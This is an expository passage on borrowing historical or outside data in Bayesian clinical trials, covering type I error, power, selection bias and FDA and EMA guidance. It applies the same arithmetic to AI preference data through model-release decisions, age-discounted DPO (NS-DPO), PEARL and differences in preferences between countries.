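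Tipping-point analysis replaces a vague dispute about whether adult data are relevant with the narrower question of how relevant they must be for the conclusion to hold. A doctor who thinks children have a 90% chance of responding like adults can accept the conclusion, while one who puts the chance at 30% can see exactly where they disagree. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best et al., 2021) used the same approach for an asthma drug, in a trial with only 25 adolescents and 551 adults to borrow from.

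However, 55% is the weight before the children's results are counted, and the final weight can be much higher. *Lessons Learnt from the Belimumab Trials in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* gives the children's odds ratio more precisely, as 1.49 (0.64 to 3.46). Fauvel and colleagues give a combined odds ratio of 1.62 for the adults. The table is a rough reconstruction from these figures, with a sceptical component worth four patients. Its tipping point is 58%, close to the official 55%. The last two columns show what would have happened if children had responded equally often to belimumab and placebo.

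| Starting weight on adults | Final weight, actual results | Probability of benefit | Final weight if no difference in children | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 60% | 93% | 46% | 73% |
| 55% | 85% | 97% | 76% | 88% |
| 75% | 93% | 99% | 88% | 94% |

The actual results raise a starting weight of 55% on the adult data to a final weight of about 85%, so the conclusion depends more on that data than a reader would expect from the 55%.

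The last two columns are more worrying. If the drug had shown no benefit in the children's trial, trust in the adult data would still have risen, from 55% to 76%. The trial was so small that a result of no difference is quite compatible with the adult effect. The sceptical component spreads 95% of its probability over odds ratios from 0.02 to 50, so it predicts a result near 1 less well than the adult data do. A narrower sceptical component would lose less weight. The FDA says only that its own component is equivalent to a very small number of patients, so the exact figures may differ.

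Another weakness is that reviewers judged 55% reasonable when they could already see it was enough. FDA itself advises developers to plan such analyses before they see the data, and Best and colleagues recommend fixing a weight for the main analysis in advance, even if a tipping-point analysis follows. But the approval didn't depend on this calculation alone. Children on belimumab also had a lower risk of severe flare-ups, and no other treatment was approved for childhood lupus.

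A developer could use a tipping-point analysis for feedback from people outside the target population. In an invented example, a company wants to release a model for nurses. Members of the public preferred the new model to the old one in 56% of 10,000 comparisons, and nurses preferred it in 54 of 100. Based on the nurses' labels alone, the probability that nurses prefer the new model is about 79%. With a flat vague component, that probability reaches 97.5% if the company gives a prior weight of about 50% to the public's judgements. The company can ask people who know nursing whether nurses are at least as likely as not to share the public's view, and it should do so before collecting the nurses' labels.

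### When new data are too scarce to reveal a conflict

Dynamic borrowing is most attractive when new data are scarce, but the same scarce data have to reveal whether the old data still apply.

Suppose people preferred shorter answers 60% of the time in a large old dataset, and the true rate is now 55%. If a developer collects 100 new labels, the standard error of the measured rate is about five points, as large as the drift itself. A conventional significance test would detect the drift only about one time in six.

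A robust mixture does no better. Suppose the old component is centred on 60% with a standard deviation of two points, and starts with a weight of 80%. If the fresh labels come out at exactly 55%, the weight on the old data rises to 95%, because 55% is much closer to the old prediction than to most of the values a flat prior allows. The estimate is about 59%, so four of the five points of bias remain.

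That error is no worse than the typical error from 100 fresh labels alone, so borrowing hasn't made this one estimate less accurate on average. But if a developer repeats the estimation many times, the bias from old data remains, while random errors tend to cancel. Borrowing can also make the stated uncertainty misleading. In simulations by Fauvel and colleagues, 95% intervals could contain the true effect much less than 95% of the time as drift grew.

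Dron and colleagues demonstrated the problem with real patients. They treated one of their four lung cancer trials as new and the other three as old. In one of the old trials, control patients had survived far longer than in the rest. Including this unusual trial made no notable difference to the result when they kept all the new trial's control patients. But when they kept only one control patient for every five treated, as a team planning to rely on borrowing might, including the unusual trial moved the estimated hazard ratio from 1.00 to 0.88. With well-matched old trials, they could use the same method to cut the control group by up to 80% with little loss of precision.

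The secukinumab trial carried the same risk with even fewer patients. If the true placebo response rate had risen to 50%, a placebo group of six would have had only an 11% chance of producing five or more responders. A result like that makes a robust mixture prior give the old trials little weight.

With enough fresh labels, a developer can reliably detect drift, but then has little reason to borrow from old comparisons. A developer needs about 785 fresh labels for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drift, while old comparisons with that much drift can provide only as much information as 100 fresh labels.

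## Can borrowing add power without adding false positives?

Even when a trial team can't measure the drift between past and current patients, it can calculate, for any given amount of drift, how often a useless drug would pass and how often a good one would fail.

### One hundred new controls and one hundred old ones

In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients get a new drug and another 100 get a placebo. Each patient receives a final score, and higher is better. The scores have a standard deviation of 1. The team declares the drug effective if the difference between the two averages, drug minus placebo, is more than 1.96 standard errors. A drug with no effect then has a 2.5% chance of being declared effective.

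The standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.141. If the drug really raises scores by 0.35, the trial has about 70% power.

Now the team adds 100 placebo patients from a past trial at full weight. The standard error falls to √(1/100 + 1/200), or 0.122, and power rises to 82%. If the past and current placebo patients have the same true average, the type I error rate stays at 2.5%.

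But suppose the past patients did worse by 0.2. They make up half of the control group, so they lower its average by 0.1, and a useless drug seems to help by 0.1. This bias is 0.82 standard errors, and the threshold for significance is 1.96, so random variation will push the useless drug past the threshold 12.6% of the time.

| Past controls compared with current ones | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|
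| Worse by 0.2 | 12.6% | 96% |
| Worse by 0.1 | 6.0% | 90% |
| The same | 2.5% | 82% |
| Better by 0.1 | 0.9% | 69% |
| Better by 0.2 | 0.3% | 53% |
| No borrowing | 2.5% | 70% |

The 96% in the top row is not a real gain, because the same bias that helps a good drug pass also helps a useless one pass. In the bottom half of the table, the trial is less likely to detect a good drug with borrowing than if the team had ignored the old records.

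The team could keep type I error at 2.5%, even if past patients did worse by 0.2, by requiring an estimated effect of 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. Power without drift would then be 53%, well below the 70% from the new patients alone. Borrowing with a stricter threshold raises power only if the team is sure that past patients did no more than about 0.09 worse.

### Why a strict limit cancels the gain

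Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, showed that this is a general problem. Many common designs have a known uniformly most powerful test, which has the highest power at every possible effect among all tests with the same type I error limit. Once a team has the old data, any rule for borrowing from them is a test of the new data. If that test keeps to the same limit, it can't have more power than the uniformly most powerful test at any effect.

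The proof is short for a trial with one arm. Suppose n patients receive the drug, their scores have standard deviation σ, and the team wants to show that the true average θ is above a fixed value θ₀. Write ȳ for the average in the new trial. The ordinary test declares success if

ȳ > θ₀ + 1.96 σ/√n

A Bayesian team also has n₀ past patients on the same drug, with average μ. It pools them with the new ones and declares success if the posterior probability that θ exceeds θ₀ is above 97.5%. With a flat initial prior, that means

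(nȳ + n₀μ) / (n + n₀) > θ₀ + 1.96 σ/√(n + n₀)

Solving for ȳ gives

ȳ > θ₀ + 1.96 σ√(n + n₀)/n − n₀(μ − θ₀)/n

The team knows everything on the right-hand side before the new trial starts. Both tests therefore declare success when ȳ exceeds a threshold, and they differ only in where that threshold lies. The type I error rate is the chance that ȳ exceeds the threshold when θ equals θ₀, so each error rate corresponds to exactly one threshold. If the team adjusts the Bayesian test until its type I error rate is 2.5%, its threshold must be θ₀ + 1.96 σ/√n. That is the ordinary test's threshold, so the two tests are identical and have the same power at every θ.

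With 100 new patients, σ = 1 and θ₀ = 0, the threshold for success without borrowing is 0.196. Borrowing from 100 past patients who averaged 0.2 lowers it to 0.077, which raises power for a true effect of 0.2 from 52% to 89% but also raises type I error from 2.5% to 22%. To bring the error back to 2.5%, the team must require a posterior probability of 99.7% instead of 97.5% (odds of 390 to 1 instead of 39 to 1). This returns the threshold to 0.196 and power to 52%, so the gain from borrowing disappears.

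Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing*, suggest calculating both standards at each interim analysis of a trial. The gap between them shows how much the conclusion depends on data from past patients, and investigators who come to doubt those data can use the ordinary test instead.

The proof also applies to dynamic borrowing. This method might seem to avoid the problem by borrowing heavily when the old and new data agree, to add power, and stopping when they disagree, to prevent false positives. But because the old data are fixed, the discount varies only with the new data, so the method is still a rule that turns each possible new result into a yes or a no.

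Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of a drug in 40 children, after 12 of 40 adults had responded to it. The drug is uninteresting if the true response rate is 20% or less, and the limit on type I error is 5%. The ordinary test requires 13 responders. Adding the adults at half weight lowers that to 12. Using a power prior whose weight depends on how well the children's and adults' results agree lowers it to 11. The error rates and power for each threshold can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

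| Responders needed among 40 children | Type I error | Power if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (no borrowing) | 4.3% | 42% |
| 12 (adults at half weight) | 8.8% | 56% |
| 11 (adaptive weight) | 16.1% | 69% |

A team that required 11 responders without looking at the adult data would get the same results as the last row. Every version has to require 13 responders again to return to a 5% false positive rate.

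Some adaptive rules do even worse than the ordinary test. In a deliberately extreme example, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues borrow from 100 adults only if the children's response rate exactly matches the adults' 30%. After they adjust the rule to meet the 5% limit on false positives, the drug succeeds with 12 responders, fails with 13, 14 or 15, and succeeds again with 16 or more, a pattern no doctor would accept.

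The result also covers the usual comparisons of two arms, provided the type I error limit must hold whatever the true control average is. The first example still reached 82% power with type I error at 2.5% because it assumed no drift and averaged over all the groups of 100 past patients the team might have had. A real team has only one such group. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the error rate with a particular group. Type I error is 4.5% if the past patients happened to score 0.1, or one standard error, below their true average, and 0.5% if they scored 0.1 above it.

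Kopp-Schneider and colleagues accept that borrowing can add power at the same false positive rate when the old data are random and come from the same distribution as the new. They consider this rare, because it amounts to treating two trials as one. Most of the later argument is about whether it makes sense to hold the old data fixed.

### Choosing how many false positives to accept

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would rather give up the strict limit on the type I error rate than have researchers stop borrowing. They note that the FDA had already dropped the limit in some cases. It accepted historical controls for certain epilepsy trials in which the type I error rate could in theory reach 100%.

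A team that gives up the limit needs another way to decide how many false positives are too many. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) proposes a sliding scale for trials with one arm. The team picks a weight between 0 and 1, which tells it the error rate it is accepting. The rate rises in proportion to the weight, from the ordinary limit at 0 to the rate under full borrowing at 1. In the one-arm example, where those rates are 2.5% and 22%, a weight of 0.25 gives 7.4%.

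The two-arm case is harder because the error rate also depends on the unknown control average. The 2025 paper starts from the fact that, for any observed control average, borrowing gives the same conclusion as an ordinary test at some other significance level. In the example with 100 past controls, that level is 4.5% if past and current controls have the same observed average, 16% if the past average was 0.2 lower, and 0.8% if it was 0.2 higher.

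Calderazzo and colleagues put a ceiling and a floor on the significance level that borrowing amounts to. With a ceiling of 10%, the team borrows fully unless that would amount to a test at more than 10%, in which case it runs the ordinary test at 10%. Type I error therefore can't exceed 10%, however large the drift. The floor limits the loss of power when past controls did better than current ones. A second version gradually returns to no borrowing as the observed difference between past and current controls grows.

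A ceiling of 2.5% would be pointless, because the test would never be more lenient than the ordinary one and would often be stricter. In this example, the ceiling has to be at least 4.5% for the team to borrow fully when the two control groups agree.

One way to choose a ceiling on the false positive rate is to compare how bad the two errors are. Under the decision theory that Calderazzo and colleagues use, a 2.5% ceiling fits a false positive that is 39 times as bad as a missed benefit, and a 10% ceiling fits one that is 9 times as bad. A ratio of 9 might suit a fatal childhood disease with no treatment, but it would be hard to defend for the tenth drug for high blood pressure.

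Friede and Röver (October 2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to how Calderazzo and colleagues calculate the error rate. The borrowing model assumes that past and current controls share one true average, but the calculation fixes that average and the past result separately, then lets only the new data vary. Friede and Röver argue that if the two are fixed far apart, the model is wrong, so a poor error rate isn't surprising. They would change the model instead of the threshold, for example by giving the past controls their own average and stating how similar the two averages are likely to be.

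They are right that a team expecting drift should put it in the model. But the team has already seen the old data when it plans the new trial, so treating those data as fixed fits its situation well. And regulators worry about type I error largely because the model may be wrong. The proposed remedy also needs a prior for how far the two averages differ, and a single past trial can't provide one. Someone still has to choose a number, but it is now a typical drift instead of an error rate, which may make it easier to discuss with doctors.

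### Which drifts should the limit cover?

In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* (November 2026), Viele accepts the mathematics and agrees that type I error matters, but questions what a strict limit on it controls. He objects to solutions in which "the worst thing data can do is exist". Viele writes for Berry Consultants, a company that designs clinical trials, including Bayesian ones.

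He asks the reader to choose an operation for patients of two subtypes that nobody can tell apart beforehand. Option A has a death rate of 2.5% in both subtypes, while option C has a death rate of 1.0% in the first and 2.6% in the second. A rule that no subtype's death rate may exceed 2.5% would require A, yet C saves more lives overall if the first subtype makes up more than about 6% of patients. If the subtypes stand for different amounts of drift and the deaths for false positives, a strict limit on type I error works like the rule that requires A.

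The comparison is fair, but full borrowing in the worked example looks more like his option D, which has death rates of 0.5% and 4.0%, than like C. D is better than A only if the first subtype makes up more than 43% of patients, so a team can't sensibly choose D without a good idea of how common each subtype is.

Suppose drift in the worked example's field follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the team knows this. The formula for the best weight then counts each past patient as a fifth of a new one, so the 100 past patients count as 20. If the team also allows for drift in its standard error, type I error averages 2.5% over all drifts and power averages 73%, up from 70% with the new patients alone.

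Borrowing can add power without adding false positives on average, but at some drifts it does add them. If past patients did worse by 0.4, which would happen only occasionally, the false positive rate in this design would be 6.5%.

Assuming that drift is centred on zero is also optimistic in medicine, where past controls have usually done worse than current ones. If past patients do worse by 0.1 on average, average type I error rises to 3.3%, which would greatly weaken the case for borrowing to gain about four points in power.

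### Picking the past trials that help

All these calculations assume that the team didn't choose its past patients for their results. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, published in November 2026, measures the effect of choosing them that way. Suppose three past trials had placebo response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, and the team drops the third because its data are old or because that trial defined response slightly differently. The average placebo rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, which makes the new drug look better by comparison. The team may sincerely believe its reason for dropping the trial, but it already knew the trial's result when it thought of that reason.

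The main simulation has 60 patients split equally between two arms, plus eight past control groups of 30 patients each. The typical response rate is 20% on the control treatment and 40% on an effective drug. True control rates vary moderately between trials. The analysis uses a robust MAP prior with 10% of its weight on the vague component, and the nominal limit on type I error is 2.5%. A second set of simulations adds a time trend, in which the typical control response rate rises from about 14% in the oldest past trial towards 20%. Each figure comes from 10,000 simulated trials.

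| Past trials used | Type I error, no trend | Power, no trend | Type I error, time trend | Power, time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20% | 39% | 2.20% | 39% |
| All eight | 2.63% | 53% | 3.95% | 58% |
| All but one, dropped at random | 2.60% | 52% | 3.95% | 58% |
| All but the one with the highest response rate | 3.48% | 57% | 5.27% | 62% |
| Only those with response rates up to 20% | 5.26% | 61% | 6.54% | 64% |
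| The set predicted to give the most power | 6.18% | 60% | 7.33% | 61% |

In the second row, which has no trend and no selection, borrowing raises power by 14 points and type I error by less than half a point. This doesn't contradict Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, because the simulation draws new past trials each time and averages over them.

The time trend alone raises type I error to 3.95%, because 30 current controls are often too few to reveal the conflict. Choosing the most favourable set raises it to 6.18% without a trend and to 7.33% with one, nearly three times the limit. This strategy also doesn't give the most power.

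Selection did the most harm when there were many small past trials, because small trials have more extreme results and a larger collection offers more combinations to choose from. A larger new trial reduced the harm but didn't remove it. With 250 patients in each arm, borrowing from the set chosen for power still gave a type I error rate of 4.35%.

The simulation study also applied these strategies to the secukinumab trial. With all eight past placebo groups, secukinumab raised the response rate by an estimated 34 percentage points. The strategy of maximizing power kept only one group and gave an estimate of 44 points. The probability of success calculated before the trial would have been 62% with that one group, 44% with all eight, and 19% with none.

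Dynamic borrowing can discount a past trial that disagrees with the new data, but it can't restore one that researchers left out. The team behind the simulation therefore recommends writing the selection criteria without using past results and listing every trial the search finds, with a reason for each exclusion. Researchers should settle the final set before the new trial begins, then test whether the conclusion changes when they omit each past trial in turn.

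A developer with 30 small batches of old preference data has even more room to choose. If the developer sees that the new model loses in one batch and then drops it because "the annotators seemed confused", the effect is the same as dropping the trial with the best controls. The developer could avoid this by choosing which batches to keep based on their dates, guides and prompts, before anyone calculates a win rate.

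### What regulators ask for in 2026

The FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian methods in the Federal Register on 12 January 2026. The FDA's page lists it as a draft, "not for implementation", with nonbinding recommendations. Statisticians were still citing it as a draft in November.

The draft doesn't require the usual 2.5% limit for every trial that borrows. FDA considers the limit useful when a prior carries no outside information, or when a team uses Bayesian calculations only to run a complicated adaptive design. When a team borrows, the FDA may instead accept a direct reading of the posterior probability. If there is a 98% probability that the drug works, there is a 2% probability that it doesn't, and regulators can decide whether that is low enough. This works only if the prior is an honest summary of the evidence, so most of the demands on drug companies concern the prior:

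- Companies should define success before the trial, usually as a minimum probability that the benefit exceeds a stated size.
- They should review all the relevant evidence by criteria they set in advance, including evidence against the drug, and show that they didn't favour the most flattering studies.
- They should justify how much they borrow and report it as an effective sample size.
- They should simulate trials in which old and new data conflict, including some where the drug has no effect.
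- They should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

Ji (2026) warns in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the computations must be transparent enough for regulators to review.

The FDA also suggests a different measure of false positives, the share of "effective" verdicts that are wrong. Suppose one in ten drugs tested in the worked example has an effect of 0.35 and the rest have none. Without borrowing, about 24% of the drugs that pass are useless. With 100 past controls and no drift, the share falls to 22%. If the past controls did worse than the current ones by 0.2, the share rises to 54%. This measure is more useful than the old one, but it is just as sensitive to drift.

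Borrowing was in use before the draft. The main analysis of a late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infections, borrowed from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. The analysis borrowed the earlier trial's comparison between randomized groups. The FDA considers this safer than borrowing past controls alone.

Europe is further behind. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a consultation on its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) from 30 January to 30 April. A concept paper only lists the questions the agency plans to address. According to RAPS, a professional association for people who work in drug regulation, the EMA plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in 2027 and the final version in 2028. In late November 2026, Viele still described the reflection paper as upcoming.

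### The same arithmetic for a model release

The worked example applies directly to deciding whether to release a model. The figures below are hypothetical.

A developer wants to replace its current model with a candidate. People rate single responses from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of one point, and the developer collects 100 fresh ratings of each model. It will release the candidate if its average is higher by more than 1.96 standard errors. The developer also adds old ratings of the current model, from the same kind of prompts, to the fresh ones at full weight. The current model hasn't changed, so there is no response shift, but the raters' standards may have drifted. The table shows how often the developer would release a candidate that is no better than the current model, and one that is 0.35 points better.

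| Raters' standards since the old ratings | Candidate | Fresh ratings only | With 100 old ratings | With 10,000 old ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No better | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Unchanged | Better | 70% | 82% | 94% |
| More generous by 0.2 points | No better | 2.5% | 12.6% | 50% |
| More generous by 0.2 points | Better | 70% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Stricter by 0.2 points | No better | 2.5% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
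| Stricter by 0.2 points | Better | 70% | 53% | 33% |

Developers usually have far more old ratings than new ones, so the last column is closer to most developers' situation. If raters have become a fifth of a point more generous, a candidate that is no better has an even chance of release.

Raters may be more likely to become stricter over time than more lenient, judging by the votes on Chatbot Arena. If so, old ratings would make the current model look better than it is, and the developer would reject real improvements. This is the opposite of the usual error with historical controls.

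A developer could also reach 82% power without old ratings by collecting about 33 more fresh ratings of each model. Matching the 94% power from 10,000 old ratings would take only about 98 more fresh ratings of each.

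## When the judges change: discounting by age and by population

A single discount can suit one old dataset, but preference data usually arrive in a stream, so a developer may hold some labels from last week and others from two years ago. People have had more time to change their minds about the older labels, which suggests reducing a label's weight as it ages.

### A weight for every age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this rule to DPO and call the result non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. They start from a Bradley-Terry model in which a response's score can change over time. The score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, t), so the same pair of responses can get different verdicts in different months. The developer wants the scores that apply now, at time T. To estimate them, NS-DPO multiplies the loss on a comparison from time t by

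γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels come from time T − 1 and keep their full weight. A label k steps older than those has a weight of γ^k. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues adapted the idea from research on bandits, problems where a system repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's outcome. For a fixed γ, the loss is mathematically identical to a power prior with a different exponent for each age, though they don't present it as a clinical method.

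At γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 13 steps, and a label 50 steps old counts for about 8%. The weights add up to about 20 however long the record is, so a developer with 1,000 steps of data has little more effective data than one with 100. The same γ discounts old labels much faster when a step is a day than when it is a six-week batch.

### Learning error and tracking error

Discounting old labels more heavily, by lowering γ, reduces the error from labels that people gave before their preferences changed, but increases the error from having too few labels. Son and colleagues call these tracking error and learning error.

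In an invented example, a developer collects 100 comparisons at each of 100 steps to estimate how often people prefer the shorter of two correct answers. The true rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The table shows the errors in the estimate of the current rate, in percentage points.

| γ | Learning error | Tracking error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
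| 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Without drift, the learning error would be the only error, and full weight would be best.

For a policy, Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, meaning the average reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for today's preferences. They make no assumption about when preferences change, but they do assume that the total change over the whole period stays below a known limit, B. Their proof uses

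γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where d is the number of features that determine a response's score. A larger possible drift therefore calls for faster forgetting. In their simplest simulation, eight parameters drift over 100 steps, and the formula gives a γ of about 0.94.

With this choice, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels. Halving it takes 16 times as many labels, whereas the usual bounds for unchanging preferences need four times as many. This rate assumes that the total drift, B, stays fixed as labels accumulate. If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, B grows with time and the bound becomes looser.

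The proof covers policies that score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features, which are much simpler than a whole language model. A developer would also have to know B, which nobody has measured for real preference data. The formula is therefore useful mainly as a reminder that γ should depend on the expected drift.

### Three kinds of simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, with training data spread over 100 time steps. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs that the trained policy ranked in line with the final preferences.

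The first test used survey questions about global issues and the share of people in each country who gave each answer. The labels followed American opinion for the first 33 steps, then shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, which they followed for roughly the last third. With γ at 0.95, NS-DPO reached over 60% accuracy, while ordinary DPO stayed around 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that DPO could in principle learn the trend, hardly helped.

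The team kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, so the drift was large by design. The discount gave more than 80% of the total weight to the last third of the data.

In the second test, a reward model called PairRM chose the preferred response in each pair up to a certain step, and another called ArmoRM chose it from then on. The team varied when the switch happened and the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed. NS-DPO's lead over methods without a discount reached 20 points when the switch came late and the models disagreed on a large share of pairs. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well.

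The weights explain much of this. The last row of the table is an added case that the team did not test.

| Step at which the labels switch | Share of labels from after the switch | Their share of the total weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |
| 91 | 10% | 40% |

When preferences switch at step 81, ordinary DPO trains on four old labels for every new one and learns the old preferences. NS-DPO gives the new labels most of the weight, so its accuracy stays above 50% even when every old label is wrong. If the switch had come at step 91, the old labels would still have outweighed the new ones, and NS-DPO would probably have failed too.

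**From helpfulness to safety.** The third test used prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Early labels favoured the response that ArmoRM scored as more helpful, and later labels favoured the one it scored as safer. NS-DPO beat DPO by over 10 points when the change was gradual. When the change was sudden, its lead was larger the more recent the switch. But for sudden switches, the team calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a real developer would seldom know so precisely. With a switch at step 66, their formula gives a γ of 0.86, which leaves the labels from before the switch with less than 1% of their weight.

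This test also shows how discounting by age can do harm. A preference for helpful answers is still valid after a company starts collecting safety labels, and Son and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety are both desirable. But the test measured accuracy as agreement with the safety scores, so a policy that had become safe but useless could have scored well. Many developers collect data on one topic after another, and if they discounted all of it by age, the latest project would outweigh the others only because it was the most recent.

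When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO matched DPO. That is encouraging, but the test set had only 500 pairs, so each accuracy figure had a margin of error of about four points. In the invented example above, a γ of 0.95 without drift raises the error only from 0.5 to 0.8 points, which would be too small a difference for such a test to detect.

The team simulated all the drift in these experiments on a schedule it wrote, and no person judged the same pair twice. The results show that discounting by age works when old labels are wrong because they are old, but not how often that happens.

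### When age is a poor guide

Voters on Chatbot Arena grew steadily more likely to reject both responses, even when the models had not changed, so the age of such a rejection is a good guide to its relevance. When voters did choose between the two responses, their choices drifted only at first. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of these choices fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months after May 2023, when few people voted and most of the models were early ones, and levelled off from December 2023.

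No single γ fits both kinds of label. A discount strong enough for "both are bad" votes would throw away months of good choices. Even for the choices alone, a steady discount would be wrong, because labels from January 2024 were still as good as new ones in August, while some from May 2023 may not have been.

Developers can't work out the right discount from their overall figures either. On Arena, "both are bad" received 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models had improved about as fast as people's standards had risen, so the change in standards barely showed in the total.

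People also change their answers for no lasting reason, and in those cases the newest label is no better than the older ones. If someone gives their settled answer 80% of the time and slips at random otherwise, the majority of their last five answers matches the settled one 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the latest answer alone. A steep discount by age would lose most of that gain.

Keswani and colleagues saw signs of both lasting change and noise when they asked people to choose between kidney patients over several sessions. They fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), so an answer's age mattered a little, at least over two weeks. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. If they had worked out what they cared about, their later answers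 deserve more weight, but if they were tired, their earlier answers do. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend methods like NS-DPO only for changes that a developer has reason to think are genuine.

### Forgetting only what has gone wrong

A developer can judge a label by whether it still predicts what people say, rather than by its age. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, built a system on this principle at Amazon Web Services. It chooses among responses from several language models for each user. A small neural network predicts how the user will rate each response, and the user rates only the one the system shows.

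Similar systems track how much evidence they have about each combination of features, such as short and formal answers. Each rating reduces the uncertainty about the combination it covers, and nothing raises that uncertainty again. If a user who liked short answers starts wanting long ones, the system's prediction becomes outdated but its uncertainty stays low. Discounting by age would fix this by raising the uncertainty about everything, including whether the user wants accurate answers.

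PEARL restores uncertainty only where a prediction has failed:

1. After each rating, it calculates the error, the gap between the predicted and actual rating on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It compares the error with a running average for that user.
3. If the error is larger than the average, it adds uncertainty about the features of that response, in proportion to the square of the error. A cap stops the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data.
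4. It updates the average, giving 70% of the weight to the latest error and 30% to the old average.

More uncertainty leads the system to show that user a wider range of responses, which quickly produces evidence about the new preference.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on ratings from PRISM's 1,500 participants, after flipping some participants' preferences. Under moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discounted or dropped all old data at the same rate. A model that never updated did worse than choosing at random.

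This drift was also simulated. PEARL reacts very strongly to single ratings. If a user's average error is 0.1 and the error on one new rating is 0.6, the average rises to 0.45. A careless click has the same effect as a real change of mind. PEARL restores some uncertainty after about 40% of ratings, which suggests it often responds to noise.

A developer with stored comparisons can't copy PEARL directly, since it needs a stream of new ratings from the same users, but can collect fresh labels on each topic and discount the old labels by how much they differ from the new ones. Suppose 1,000 comparisons about arithmetic and 1,000 about length are all 50 steps old. With a discount by age at γ = 0.95, each set counts as about 77 labels. If nothing has changed about arithmetic but the win rate for short answers has moved by ten points, then under the formula for the best weight, the first set would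 count as 1,000 labels and the second as 24.

Measuring disagreement takes many fresh labels. Reliably detecting a five-point drift takes about 785, so checking 20 topics would take nearly 16,000. Measuring the feedback's age requires no new labels. Most developers could collect enough labels to measure disagreement on a few broad topics where they suspect a change, but would have to guess a discount for the rest.

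### How much do preferences differ between countries?

Labels from the wrong population can mislead even when they are new. Developers have many such labels because a few countries supply most of the annotators. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 40% of participants in PRISM came from the United States and Britain, even though it covers 75 countries.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured how people's choices between chatbot responses vary within and between countries. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel tips, and picked one of four responses to each. For most requests, one response leaned towards one set of values, such as religion and tradition,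 another leaned the opposite way, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a chatbot's default answer.

In all five countries, the average person was close to the balanced position, but many people in each country leaned clearly one way or the other. Nationality would therefore be a poor predictor of which response someone wanted.

Agarwal and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They took answers that 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe gave to a long-running survey of values. A simple statistical model used the answers to identify each person's country correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

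The two results are compatible because small differences add up over many questions. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with each of 41 unrelated statements. Guessing which of the two countries a person comes from would be right 60% of the time using one answer and about 90% of the time using all 41.

The value of borrowing labels from another group depends on the gap between the two groups' averages, not on how much individuals overlap. In this example the gap is 20 points. By the earlier formula for drift, any number of labels from one country would be worth at most six from the other on such a question, even if individuals in the two countries overlap a great deal.

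Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether training can use these differences. They had language models turn survey answers into about 500,000 preference pairs representing people in 20 countries, then used DPO to train separate models for five of those countries. Each country's data moved the model's answers closer to an independent profile of that country's culture, and reduced the average error by up to 27.7% against the comparison methods. In a separate study, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the retrained models' answers to be more typical of their country's values. Because language models wrote the preference pairs, these results may not carry over to choices people make themselves.

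### What pooling does to a minority

When a developer pools labels from groups that disagree, training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In an invented example, group A supplies 80% of the labels and prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time. Group B supplies the other 20% and prefers it 30% of the time. The shorter answer wins 62% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.49 points higher.

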